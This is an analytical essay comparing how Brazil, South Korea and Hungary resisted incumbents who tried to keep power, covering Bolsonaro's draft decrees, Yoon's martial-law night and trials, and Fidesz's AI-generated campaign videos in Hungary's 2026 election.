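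The electoral court announced the result that evening. Arthur Lira, the speaker of the lower house and an ally of Bolsonaro, recognised it within hours, as did US President Joe Biden and other foreign leaders. According to Carothers and Carrier, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and other American officials had already pressed Bolsonaro's government and the military to respect the vote and warned them against a coup. Quick recognition made it harder for Bolsonaro to present the outcome as undecided. If Lira had instead called for an inquiry into the voting machines, he would have given Bolsonaro's claims institutional credibility.

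Bolsonaro said nothing for two days. He then spoke briefly without conceding, and his chief of staff announced that the transition would begin.

### The draft decree

Much of what the public knows about the following weeks comes from testimony that people at the meetings later gave to the federal police and the Supreme Court. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes commanded the army, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior the air force and Admiral Almir Garnier Santos the navy. Freire Gomes and Baptista told police that Bolsonaro had more than once shown them draft decrees for staying in power and that they had refused, according to Brasil de Fato's *Ex-comandantes de Exército e FAB confirmam golpismo de Bolsonaro* (2024).

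Police found one such draft at the home of Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's former justice minister. According to Congresso em Foco's *Anderson Torres dava suporte jurídico ao golpe, afirma general*, it would have imposed a "state of defence", an emergency measure in the Brazilian constitution, on the electoral court to change the election result. General Freire Gomes said that Torres had explained the legal side of the plan to the commanders, but Torres disputed his account. A Supreme Court record published by Congresso em Foco (2026) shows that they disagreed about Torres's role as legal adviser and about how closely the draft from a meeting on 7 December resembled the one in his house.

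The witnesses also disagree about how forcefully the army commander refused. Baptista said Freire Gomes told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. In court in May 2025, Freire Gomes denied threatening to arrest Bolsonaro, while Baptista stood by his version (Correio Braziliense, 2025). Freire Gomes did tell police that he had rejected the idea from the start and warned Bolsonaro that he could face legal consequences, according to JURIST's *Former Brazil military officials say former president Bolsonaro called meetings to discuss* (2024).

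Both of Garnier's fellow commanders said that he had offered Bolsonaro his support, and Baptista said that the offer included troops. Garnier denied this in court.

Bolsonaro acknowledged to the Supreme Court that he had discussed exceptional measures in the meetings with military leaders but said he had never intended a coup, according to The Brazilian Report's *One step closer to Bolsonaro's coup trial*. His defence has some legal basis, since the constitution lets a president declare a state of defence, subject to approval by Congress, or ask Congress to authorise a state of siege. But these powers exist for emergencies such as grave threats to public order, and neither lets a president overturn an election. By then, his air force commander had also told him that the inspectors had found no fraud. The Supreme Court convicted him in 2025, although one justice, Luiz Fux, voted to acquit.

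The army's refusal may have prevented a coup attempt. Baptista told police that one would "possibly" have taken place if Freire Gomes had agreed, according to Daily Journal. Baptista had an interest in presenting the refusals as decisive, because he had attended the meetings and had not made them public at the time. But a defendant also said that Bolsonaro backed out because the generals withdrew their support, in a recording cited by the MPF, Brazil's federal prosecution service. He described an armed team waiting only for the president's signature, and said the generals withdrew the day before it was due to act. The defendant also claimed that Lula's party had bought the generals, so the recording is better evidence of what the plotters expected than of what happened inside the army.

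Freire Gomes and Baptista therefore probably prevented an attempt. It is less clear whether it would have succeeded. Lower-ranking officers might have disobeyed, and Congress, the courts and the United States had already accepted Lula's victory. The army commander's answer mattered most, because the navy alone could hardly have controlled Brasília, an inland capital with a large army garrison.

### The riot of 8 January

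Bolsonaro flew to the United States before the inauguration, and Lula took office on 1 January 2023. Thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters had camped outside army bases for weeks, calling on the military to intervene. On 8 January, a crowd stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. The rioters were trying to provoke a coup, according to The Star's *Former Brazil military chiefs implicate Bolsonaro in coup conspiracy* (2024).

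Freire Gomes has a reputation as the man who stopped the coup, but on 29 December he called off a police operation to clear the camp outside army headquarters in Brasília. According to Brasil de Fato, a general who received the order told a congressional inquiry that Freire Gomes had wanted to avoid a clash just before the inauguration and to leave clearing the camp to the army. The camp was still there when the riot began, and many of the rioters marched from it. Clearing it in December might have prevented the riot, or might have brought the violence forward to the inauguration.

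The authorities in the capital had also received warnings. Marília de Alencar, an intelligence official in the district's security department, testified that her office and other agencies had reported talk of occupying public buildings, according to Brasil de Fato. She had reason to defend her record, since investigators were examining her conduct, and the Supreme Court later also convicted her. If her account is right, the people who received the warnings were at fault for not putting enough police in front of the buildings.

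Lula responded by placing the district's police under federal control, and they retook the buildings that evening. He chose not to hand the capital's security to the army under a public-order decree, which would have given soldiers authority over Brasília on the day a crowd was urging them to seize power.

### Why one government left and the other had to be refused

Carothers and Carrier attribute both defeats to civic groups that kept telling people what was happening to their democracy and to opposition leaders who reached beyond their usual supporters. Evidence from the campaigns fits this explanation, but Carothers and Carrier studied only countries where the incumbent lost, so they could not check how often similar efforts fail.

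These causes help explain why the incumbents lost, but not how they responded. Bolsonaro came closer than PiS to breaking the constitution, even though PiS seemed better placed to resist the result. PiS had spent eight years filling the courts with its own appointees, while Bolsonaro faced a Supreme Court that had opposed him throughout.

One likely reason is that PiS kept some protection after leaving government. Duda still had his veto, and the party's judges kept their seats. Bolsonaro had no comparable protection, and he faced investigations by judges he had spent years threatening. The type of government probably mattered too. A Polish prime minister needs a majority in the Sejm, so Morawiecki could not govern once 248 deputies had agreed on Tusk. A Brazilian president can stay in office without a majority in Congress and commands the armed forces until his term ends. Bolsonaro had also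 spent years bringing military officers into politics, so he had reason to think they might help him stay in power. No evidence has emerged that PiS leaders asked the Polish army for such help.

Bolsonaro had appointed all three of the commanders he called to those meetings. Two of them refused him anyway.

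## Why did South Korea's martial-law decree fail within hours?

Unlike Bolsonaro, who sounded out his commanders before acting and never signed a decree, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol acted first, and his most senior commanders obeyed him. On the night of 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on live television and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Legislators voted the decree down about two and a half hours after the declaration, and Yoon withdrew it before dawn.

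### The night of 3 December

Yoon's conservative People Power Party (PPP) held 108 of the Assembly's 300 seats. The opposition, led by the Democratic Party, had rejected government bills, cut the budget and repeatedly impeached officials. Yoon called eleven ministers to his office that evening, but several later testified he simply told them his decision, as reported in KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. He went on air at 10:27 p.m. and said martial law would protect the country from "anti-state forces".

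The army then issued a decree that took effect at 11 p.m. It banned all political activity, including by the Assembly and the parties, and placed the news media under military control.

Yoon also wanted his opponents arrested. At about 10:53 p.m. he called Hong Jang-won, first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, and told him to "round them all up", according to Herald Business' *Special prosecutor moves to indict ex-NIS deputy chief Hong Jang-won*. Hong said that Yeo In-hyung, who ran the military's counterintelligence command, then gave him a list of politicians to detain, including Lee Jae-myung, the Democratic Party leader. Other troops went to the National Election Commission, where Yeo had ordered them to seize the servers.

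Police closed the gates of the Assembly, let people with passes through for a while, and then closed them again. Latecomers climbed the fence, including Lee, who streamed his climb live, and the Assembly's speaker, Woo Won-shik. Special forces arrived by helicopter at about 11:40 p.m. and broke windows to get into the main building, while staff and citizens barricaded the entrances. Prosecutors say that at 12:43 a.m. the head of the Capital Defense Command told one of his colonels that the legislators had to be dragged out.

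At 1:02 a.m. the legislators voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law. Yoon waited until about 4:30 a.m. to announce that he would lift it.

### The rule that made the vote binding

Article 77 of the South Korean constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. It also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it, and the president cannot veto that demand. The demand needs 151 votes however many members attend, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

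Members from outside Yoon's party held 192 seats. He had to keep at least 42 of them out of the chamber, and more if any of his own side joined them. He had no lawful way to do this. Article 77's list of what martial law may restrict includes the press, public assembly and the powers of the executive and the courts, but not the legislature.

The Seoul Central District Court later based its judgment against Yoon on his use of the army to stop the Assembly from working. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the judges declined to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, because that might deter a president from acting in a real emergency.

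### Crowds, phones and party allies

Yoon's broadcast gave his opponents their first warning, more than an hour before the helicopters arrived. Legislators and thousands of Seoul residents used that time to reach the Assembly. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Soldier and the Democratic State* describes a crowd ranging from students to elderly people. Although the crowd had no power to revoke the decree, it could block doors and vehicles, and soldiers could not clear it quickly without hurting people in front of cameras.

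Phones and the internet kept working all night. Lee used his livestream to call people to the Assembly, and television stations ignored the decree and kept reporting. An appeals court found that the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, had discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media outlets, and KSL reports that the Supreme Court let that finding stand. The outlets stayed on air, however. It is hard to say how much the live video added, since many people would have come anyway after seeing Yoon on television. Working phones probably mattered more to the legislators, who had to find out which gates were shut and where the fence was unguarded.

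Eighteen PPP members voted against their own president. The other 172 votes were more than enough to pass the resolution, but the PPP votes made it difficult for Yoon to dismiss the result as an opposition manoeuvre. Most other PPP members never reached the chamber. Prosecutors later charged Choo Kyung-ho, the party's floor leader at the time, with obstructing the vote, but a court acquitted him in autumn 2026.

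Yoon's allies in his party, the PPP, could block his removal because impeachment needs two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes. A first attempt on 7 December failed because nearly all PPP members boycotted the vote. The second passed a week later by 204 to 85, with at least twelve of the votes in favor coming from the PPP.

### Officers who delayed or declined

The best-documented refusal was by Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who received a request at 10:46 p.m. to clear the helicopters to cross Seoul's airspace. He asked what the flight was for, got no clear answer and said no. He refused three times in all. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) credits him with delaying the troops by 40 minutes.

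Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, also describes military lawyers who objected. At the counterintelligence command, Colonel Yoon Bi-na and all six of her legal colleagues opposed seizing the election commission's servers, arguing that a search without a specified crime would be illegal. In the army's 1st Corps, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised that an order to set up a joint operations room with the police was unlawful. Her corps sent no troops, though others did.

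Nobody opened fire at the Assembly. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki received orders there to drag out legislators and disperse the crowd, but did little to carry them out. He later testified that soldiers owe obedience only when their mission is to defend the country and its people. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* adds that a special forces brigade commander kept the live ammunition in his possession and told his soldiers to avoid contact with civilians.

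Some of the people Won praises both hindered and helped the decree that night. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, ignored an order to arrest legislators but sent officers to close off the Assembly. A court has since sentenced him to twelve years in prison.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is the most disputed. At 12:43 a.m., his commander told him that the legislators had to come out. He testified that he questioned the order and told follow-up troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. The defence ministry gave him a medal for this in 2025, but in August 2026 a new team of special prosecutors charged him with playing a key role in the insurrection.

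The prosecutors' case depends on when Cho gave his orders. At 11:17 p.m., according to Segye Ilbo's *“서강대교 넘지마라” 조성현 대령 결국 재판행…내란 혐의*, he told his units to take riot batons and go to the Assembly. The Assembly voted at 1:02 a.m. At about 1:04, Cho told a major who had reached the bridge that the job was to pull everyone out of the building. He did not tell the major to wait nearby until about 1:20, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘내부고발’ 홍장원, ‘회군 지시’ 조성현 재판행...내란특검 판단 뒤집혔다*. If those times are right, Cho's famous order may have prevented a second push against the building, but it did not help the legislators hold their vote. Cho says he thought the deployment was a surprise counterterrorism exercise, and that he held troops at the bridge to avoid carrying out the mission. The court has not yet ruled.

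### Restraint or incompetence?

The Diplomat argues that disobedience in the lower ranks played a crucial part in stopping Yoon, but much of its evidence suggests bad planning. A retired general said that field commanders received orders as broad as "occupy the National Assembly", with nothing on logistics or the use of force. The district court also concluded that the plan was not very sophisticated, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Yoon announced martial law before his troops were in place, nobody had cleared the airspace, and the police started keeping people out but then let them in.

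Secrecy explains much of this. Yoon could not brief hundreds of officers beforehand without risking a leak, so they received strange orders late at night with little or no explanation. Commanders told one special forces unit only that the situation with North Korea was serious. Officers who don't know what an operation is for are more likely to ask, and Colonel Kim asked that question before refusing to approve the helicopter flight. The refusal supports both explanations, because better planners would have arranged the flight in advance and a less careful officer would have approved it.

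The timeline helps to separate the effect of bad planning from that of the soldiers' restraint. Even after the delay, special forces were at the Assembly for about 80 minutes before the vote. Bad planning had allowed enough legislators to get inside, but armed soldiers could still have stopped them by forcing their way into the chamber and removing people. In that last hour, the outcome depended on how much violence the soldiers were prepared to use.

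Yoon or his generals may have been responsible for some of the restraint. The district court noted efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force, and cited them as one reason for sentencing Yoon to life imprisonment instead of death. Yoon maintains that he only meant to warn the public about the opposition's conduct. The Constitutional Court rejected that defence, which is hard to reconcile with orders to drag legislators out of their seats. Whatever limits Yoon or his generals set, Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki did less than his orders required.

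So Yoon's incompetence probably mattered more than his soldiers' restraint before midnight, and less afterward. If he had sealed the National Assembly before announcing the decree on air, he might have won without asking any soldier to use force against a legislator. His mistakes left him dependent on violence that his soldiers were reluctant to use. A future plotter could fix the planning fairly easily, but soldiers' reluctance would be harder to fix unless he could send automated forces instead.

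### Removal, a new election and the trials

Impeachment suspended Yoon from office on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court then took 111 days to decide whether to remove him, its longest deliberation in an impeachment case, according to Korea Pro. In January, Yoon used the presidential security service to block investigators who had come to detain him. His supporters stormed the courthouse when a court extended his detention, as ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* recounts. On 4 April 2025, all eight justices voted to remove him. Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed on 3 June, with 49.4% of the vote to 41.2% for the PPP's candidate.

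Prosecutors have indicted 75 people over martial law, 56 of them on insurrection charges, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. Yoon is a defendant in several trials (Hwang 2026, *Two years after martial law*). In one, prosecutors accuse him of using drones to provoke North Korea and so create a pretext for martial law.

| Defendant | Latest sentence | Status in early December 2026 |
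|---|---|---|
| Yoon, for leading an insurrection | Life | Appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon, for obstructing his arrest and related offences | 7 years | Final since July 2026 |
| Yoon, over drones sent to North Korea | 30 years | Appeal verdict due 4 December 2026 |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | 30 years | Appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | 12 years | Appeal pending |
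| Five senior military commanders | 9 to 18 years | First-trial verdicts, September 2026 |
| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | 15 years | Supreme Court returned the case to the appeals court, November 2026 |

The Supreme Court first ruled on the declaration itself on 19 November 2026, in Han's case. It had "no doubt" that martial law had been unconstitutional and unlawful. But it also made insurrection harder to prove, by requiring that a defendant was at least willing to see the constitutional order undermined, not just aware that it might be. By nine votes to three, the justices found too little proof that Han had meant to help Yoon when he proposed a cabinet meeting before the declaration. Lower courts had already acquitted fifteen people of insurrection charges, most of them less senior, and the stricter test may help other defendants.

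Prosecutors disagree about whether to charge officers who obeyed at first and then stopped. The original special counsel charged few soldiers, partly because it feared damaging a military that relies on obedience. *“서강대교 넘지 말라” 조성현도 기소… 종합특검 ‘성과 내기’ 논란* (Ha, 2026) reports that one official on that team called it hindsight to prosecute people for failing to refuse. The team that charged Colonel Cho also charged Hong Jang-won, the intelligence official who had revealed the arrest order. It alleges that he helped his agency support martial law, which he denies.

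These prosecutions could affect what officers do in a future crisis. If the courts excuse anyone who stops once the outcome is clear, officers can safely wait to see who wins. But an officer who begins to have doubts in the second hour may decide that he has nothing to gain by stopping if the courts punish everyone who obeyed during the first. The charges also give Yoon's lawyers grounds to attack two important witnesses against him. An appeals court found Hong's testimony credible on the same day that prosecutors indicted Hong.

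### Why the response was so fast

When a democracy erodes slowly, people argue about whether it is in danger. But South Koreans could see soldiers breaking the windows of their parliament, so they could recognise what Yoon was doing whether or not they agreed with his complaints. The district court convicted him even though it accepted that the constitution offers too few ways out of a deadlock between president and Assembly.

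Opponents also had an obvious remedy, which was to assemble 151 legislators that night to vote against the decree. No single vote can undo gradual backsliding that involves a decade of appointments and legal changes.

That clarity did not produce lasting agreement. After Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026, PPP leader Jang Dong-hyeok endorsed Yoon's reasons for declaring martial law. On the second anniversary of the declaration, Jang accused the government of exploiting the episode to brand his party as insurrectionists, according to The Korea Times' *Rival parties trade barbs on 2nd anniv. of martial law declaration* (2026).

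The Democratic Party, now in government, is seeking to impeach the chief justice over the ruling in Han's case. Some of its leaders call the ruling a "judicial insurrection", while the Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Two years after martial law* treats the impeachment drive as a threat to the constitutional order. South Koreans are finding it much harder to agree about an elected majority using a lawful procedure against a court than about soldiers in parliament.

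## How did Hungary's opposition win against a government that campaigned with AI?

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party lost Hungary's election of 12 April 2026 after working for sixteen years to take control of the country's institutions, which Yoon had tried to do in South Korea in one night. Fidesz had also filled the campaign with AI-generated videos, on a scale that no other government in the European Union had attempted. The winner was Tisza, a party that had become a serious force only two years earlier under Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member. No other election has tested as directly whether an incumbent that uses AI can avoid defeat, although this one mostly tested one use of AI.

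### What Fidesz had built

Fidesz held a two-thirds majority in parliament for most of the period after 2010, which let it amend the constitution without help from other parties. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), the Council of Europe observers' report, describes how the party used that majority to rewrite the electoral system and choose the people who ran the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service and the media regulator.

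Hungarians elect 106 of their 199 members of parliament in single-seat districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the other 93 from party lists. These rules turn a lead in votes into a much larger lead in seats. In 2024, parliament redrew more than a third of the districts without involving an independent body, and in 2025 it abolished limits on campaign spending.

The government was also the country's largest advertiser and favoured friendly media when buying space. Pro-government groups, including one large media foundation, had more money and reach than independent outlets, especially in local news. On the public television channel M1, the government received about 43% of the airtime in campaign news and Fidesz another 22%, mostly neutral or positive. Tisza received about 29%, most of it negative. Orbán wrote to voters on official letterhead about the war in Ukraine,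 his main campaign theme, according to ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026). The government sent similar messages to people who had given it their contact details when registering for public programmes.

Political Capital, a think tank in Budapest, calls Orbán's system an informational autocracy, meaning it kept power mainly by controlling what people heard and less by force. Such a system depends on people believing that the leader is competent and irreplaceable. Even many Hungarians who were unhappy with Fidesz had come to think it would always win.

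The system had worked well in 2022. Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, says in Lakmusz's *Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026) that more than half of voters that year believed an opposition government would send Hungarian men to the front.

### Executions, phone calls and invented statements

*Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó et al., 2026) catalogued the AI videos that reached the most people or caused the most argument. Fidesz politicians posted some on their own Facebook pages. Many of the most-played ones came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a new group. One of NEM's founders was a candidate on Fidesz's national list, according to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief drawing on work by the fact-checking site Lakmusz.

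| What the video showed | Who posted it | Date | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon about Tisza's supposed domestic policies | NEM | October 2025 | 28 million |
| A "Tisza Santa Claus" bringing a family harmful gifts | NEM | December 2025 | 17 million |
| Magyar and a colleague taking a young man from his home to be a soldier | NEM | October 2025 | 10 million |
| Ukraine's president spying on users of Tisza's mobile app | NEM | November 2025 | 10 million |
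| Magyar muttering in a straitjacket | NEM | October 2025 | 7.4 million |
| The president of the European Commission phoning Magyar with instructions | Orbán and NEM | February 2026 | 5.5 million |
| A Hungarian soldier's execution | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | February 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Magyar announcing pension cuts | Fidesz's campaign manager | October 2025 | 500,000 |

The 33-second execution video became the best known abroad. It shows a young girl waiting for her father to come home from a war, where soldiers capture and kill him. In the text posted with it, Fidesz claimed that Magyar could not say no to Brussels and would send Hungarians to die in Ukraine.

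Monitors disagreed about how deceptive the video was. Demény and colleagues call it fully realistic. Lakmusz thought most viewers would recognise it as AI and chose not to fact-check it, but warned that such scenes can still upset people who know they are fictional. EDMO describes the video as unlabelled, but ODIHR found an AI label on the version on Fidesz's main page.

Fidesz politicians also used AI to make fake videos of their opponents speaking. Campaign manager Balázs Orbán, who is not related to the prime minister, posted a realistic video of Magyar talking about pension cuts. Other people associated with Tisza had made the statements, but Magyar never had, and he announced that he would file a criminal complaint. Another Fidesz politician made a video in which István Kapitány of Tisza appeared to say a sentence that pro-government media had already distorted. The video had an AI label,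 but viewers could easily miss it.

AI often added to older methods of deception. The video about the young man taken from his home includes a real clip of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, a former head of the armed forces who had joined Tisza. He seems to call for the return of military service, but in the full sentence he had said that Hungary was not in a situation that required it.

Pro-government media also circulated a fake, AI-written Tisza manifesto that included a tax on pets, according to *Hungary's 2026 Election* by Krekó, Demény and colleagues. A court ordered the news site Index to correct a story about Tisza's supposed tax plans, but Index did so only after the election. A tabloid about the fake promises went to every household despite a court ruling.

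### Distortions on the opposition side

Tisza made misleading claims too. Its manifesto presented price statistics as if some products had become 15 to 24 times more expensive between 2010 and 2025, and one of its leading politicians used poor data to suggest that Hungary had a worse emigration problem than Poland. *Fabricating proof* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Magyar and several colleagues posted AI-generated magazine covers showing them as *Time*'s Person of the Year.

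The most realistic AI videos on the opposition side came from Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, a smaller party that wanted to end voting rights for Hungarians living abroad. In six invented street interviews, these voters say they will vote for Orbán or Fidesz, and each exchange ends in mocking laughter. Each video had between 141,000 and 330,000 views.

Monitors found less AI content from the opposition than from Fidesz and its allies. In *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, Fülöp and Teczár (2026) argue that the two sides' falsehoods were not equivalent. Both are journalists at Lakmusz, which checks claims from both sides by the same standards. They point out that dozens of government-controlled outlets repeated Fidesz's claims about conscription, while Tisza had no comparable network.

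### Advertising after the ban

Fidesz had long relied on paid online ads. In the first nine months of 2025, the party, government agencies and their allies spent €9.2 million on political ads on Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook. That was 87% of all such spending in Hungary, by Political Capital's count. Both companies then stopped accepting political ads in the EU because they objected to its new transparency rules.

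Fidesz's allies kept advertising anyway. Meta had to identify an ad as political before removing it, and cartoons or fictional scenes without well-known politicians seem to have passed its filters more easily. Meta often acted only after an ad had reached hundreds of thousands of people, and the advertiser could then resubmit it. Meta classified the Santa Claus ads as political only after they had finished running.

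Some of this advertising targeted a single district near Budapest, where the justice minister was the Fidesz candidate. Two anonymous pages, Not Our War and Not Our Path, aimed all 473 of their ads at it. Four of their AI war videos received between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, in a district with about 76,000 voters.

But total advertising fell. Lakmusz found that NEM spent at least €62,000 on political ads in the month after Meta's ban. Before the ban, Fidesz and its allies had together spent about €1 million a month on the two companies' platforms. NEM was only one advertiser, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Political Capital and Lakmusz both concluded that evasion fell well short of replacing the advertising Fidesz had lost.

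### Did the videos persuade anyone?

The play counts overstate how many people saw the videos. The Santa Claus video had 17 million plays in a country with 8.1 million registered voters. According to Meta's records, it reached at least 1.9 million different users, which is still a large audience for a single video.

In late March, the polling company Medián interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone for Political Capital. Of these, 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were made or altered with AI. The share was 88% among Tisza supporters and 53% among Fidesz supporters. Part of that gap may reflect who noticed the AI, because people who mistake a fake for real footage will not report seeing one. Of those who had noticed such videos, 37% said one had fooled them at some point.

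The AI videos did not persuade most Hungarians of Fidesz's central message, that Ukraine and the West wanted to draw the country into the war. Political Capital found that 62% of Hungarians rejected this claim, although 78% of government supporters accepted it. In polls by Policy Solutions, another research institute, the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, though it might have fallen further without the videos. Political Capital also treats it as a sign of the videos' failure that nine in ten respondents called AI-manipulated video in politics entirely unacceptable. This is weaker evidence, because people can disapprove of an advertisement and still be influenced by it.

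Ágnes Urbán, who directs the media research group Mérték Media Monitor, thinks Fidesz started using AI "too early and in too cheap a way". In autumn 2025, pro-government pages were already posting obviously fake pictures, such as one of a German politician leading Magyar on a leash. Hungarians therefore had months to learn what AI content looked like before the campaign intensified. Urbán also thinks the government's scare story had lost its effect. In 2024, public television had shown which parts of Budapest a nuclear bomb would destroy, and it was hard to frighten people more than that.

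Her account suggests that a government with better videos and a fresher message might do better. Nobody can say how many votes the videos won or lost, because there was no comparable Hungarian election without them. Fülöp and Teczár argue that no one can prove such effects on a result in either direction.

### Why Tisza won

Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, and Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). The radical-right party Mi Hazánk took the other six. Turnout was a record 79.56%. The electoral system that had favoured Fidesz now gave Tisza 71% of the seats, enough to amend the constitution.

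Tisza had caught up with Fidesz before most of the AI videos appeared and before the advertising ban. In June 2025, Medián found that 53% of Hungarians considered Magyar competent to be prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, and that 42% expected Tisza to win, compared with 38% for Fidesz. So whatever ended the belief that Orbán was irreplaceable had already happened by then.

The economy is an obvious explanation. Growth had stalled, inflation had been exceptionally high, and public services were getting worse. Urbán says she may have overestimated the power of propaganda, because a forecast based on economic data had predicted Fidesz's vote fairly well. Krekó is wary of attributing the result to the economy alone, since Fidesz had previously persuaded voters to blame their problems on migrants, Brussels or the war. Fidesz had built its campaigns on moral outrage, and Krekó thinks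 it lost its credibility with voters in 2024, when the public learned that the president, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man convicted of trying to cover up a paedophile crime.

Handouts no longer helped the government either. In 2025, it offered cheap mortgages, tax exemptions for mothers and an extra month's pension. Tisza still led by 17 points in a poll that December among voters who had decided on a party.

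A weak economy and a scandal gave voters reasons to leave Fidesz, but they also needed a party they thought could win. Magyar had benefited from Orbán's system before he attacked it in an online interview in February 2024. DW's *Magyar's Tisza secures two-thirds majority in parliament* (2026) notes that he took over Tisza when it was relatively unknown. The party won about 30% of the vote in the 2024 European election.

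Magyar's past in Fidesz made him harder to attack. Direkt36's *We were deceiving ourselves*, an investigation based on interviews with nearly twenty anonymous sources, describes a team of 15 to 20 people at Fidesz headquarters who searched opponents' statements for damaging material. In 2022, the team had helped exploit a remark by the opposition's candidate about sending military aid to Ukraine. They found nothing similar on Magyar. In early 2025, the government banned the Budapest Pride march, partly hoping he would defend it and look like an ally of the liberal left, but he refused to get involved.

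Magyar also knew how Fidesz ran smear campaigns, and he used leaks and inside information to warn the public about attacks before they came. Psychologists call this prebunking. Research suggests that people resist a manipulative message better if they were warned about it first, but Political Capital did not measure how much the warnings helped in Hungary.

Several smaller opposition parties withdrew their lists in Tisza's favour. Splitting the opposition vote in Hungary's single-seat districts could have let Fidesz keep power. Poland's opposition could win with three separate lists because seats there are roughly proportional to votes.

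Tisza also campaigned from village to village, which let it bypass the pro-government local press. One Fidesz candidate realised on election night that he had lost his district because he was losing small towns he had won in 2022. Tisza's local organisation could explain his result, but so could a general swing against Fidesz.

Fidesz posted more online but attracted less attention. Between mid-January and mid-March, Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts received 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, while Orbán's top 50 received 2.8 million. Fidesz tried to close the gap by recruiting supporters to share its posts. Local party chairs had to sign up 200 people each, and one told Direkt36 that he met the quota only by adding his child and an 80-year-old neighbour. Magyar's high engagement probably reflects how popular he already was more than why people supported him.

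Urbán says it is "hard to overestimate" the importance of the advertising ban. She suspects that Fidesz would otherwise have spent enormous sums attacking Tisza's candidates one by one. Krekó also thinks the ban mattered but is less sure that more ads would have worked. Fidesz had spent more on online ads than anyone else in Europe in 2024 and still did worse than it expected. Tisza was already ahead when the ban began, so the ban probably mainly made it harder for Fidesz to catch up.

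### Did Fidesz believe its own propaganda?

Political Capital argues that Fidesz leaders had called themselves unbeatable for so long that they came to believe it. Pollsters close to the government helped sustain this belief. In early March, the research institute Századvég privately told the party that it would win 66 of the 106 districts in a good scenario and 54 in a bad one, but it won ten. Shortly before the vote, a police captain and an army captain gave interviews accusing people in or close to the government of serious abuses. Orbán ordered another poll to measure the damage, and it put Fidesz two points ahead.

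Some evidence, however, suggests that Fidesz's leaders knew they were in trouble, even if they did not know how much. Orbán's previous campaign manager had told him in 2025 that his own methods could not win the election, and in January 2026 the party returned to Ukraine as a subject because its support was not growing. The people who spoke to Direkt36 also had an interest in blaming their superiors, and Fidesz's communications director dismissed the polling story by saying there had been "as many surveys as stars on the sky". Self-deception probably explains why Fidesz did not change course sooner, but it does not explain why the party was behind.

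### What kind of test Hungary was

Hungary's opposition had protections that others might lack. The advertising ban applied only in the EU, so a similar government elsewhere could have kept buying ads. Orbán's government pressured independent journalists and civil society groups but did not carry out mass repression. In June 2025, it shelved a bill meant to cripple them, and weeks later a record crowd marched at Budapest Pride despite a ban on the march. Independent online media had a large audience, and Magyar could travel and speak throughout the campaign.

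Fidesz used AI mostly to make videos and pictures for a mass audience. The election therefore provides little evidence about using AI to watch and punish opponents, or about chatbots that argue with voters one at a time, which several experiments on AI persuasion have tested.

The count was honest too. International observers rated the voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited and found almost no problems with the counts they watched. Members chosen by Fidesz and its parliamentary majority dominated the National Election Commission and often voted as a bloc on campaign complaints. But party representatives sat in many polling stations, which would have made it hard to change the result unnoticed.

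### Why Orbán conceded

On election night, Fidesz leaders at first dismissed the independent polls as an attempt to discredit the victory they expected. Before 8 p.m., a candidate called Orbán to say he was losing his district, and Orbán replied that the problem was nationwide. Orbán was angry, according to Direkt36's sources. But PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that he conceded based on the preliminary results.

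None of the insiders in Direkt36's investigation describes a debate about refusing to leave office, so any explanation of why Orbán left is partly guesswork. The size of the defeat would have made a claim of fraud hard to believe. Fidesz's leaders had expected to win, so they may also have had no plan for contesting a loss.

Orbán may also have thought that losing would do him little lasting harm. A source close to him said that in summer 2025 he had talked about watching the football World Cup after a defeat, and expected Magyar's inexperience to turn the public back in Orbán's favour by autumn. Fidesz's communications director called it "nonsense" that Orbán saw a quick return to power as his worst case. If the source is right, Orbán expected that if he lost, he would keep much of the system he had built, as PiS had done in Poland. Tisza's two-thirds majority, which he had not foreseen,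 removed much of that protection.

By 14 April, Fidesz was more worried about being in opposition. Its party director, Gábor Kubatov, warned defeated candidates at a meeting that they might face investigations under the new government and urged them to delete sensitive information from their devices.

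## Which conditions do recoveries share?

In Brazil, Poland, South Korea and Hungary, opposition groups worked together and could still reach the public, and the army did not keep the incumbent in power. Political scientists who compare larger sets of recoveries report similar features. But most of them have studied countries where the incumbent lost, so these features need checking against countries where the incumbent survived, such as Venezuela and Türkiye.

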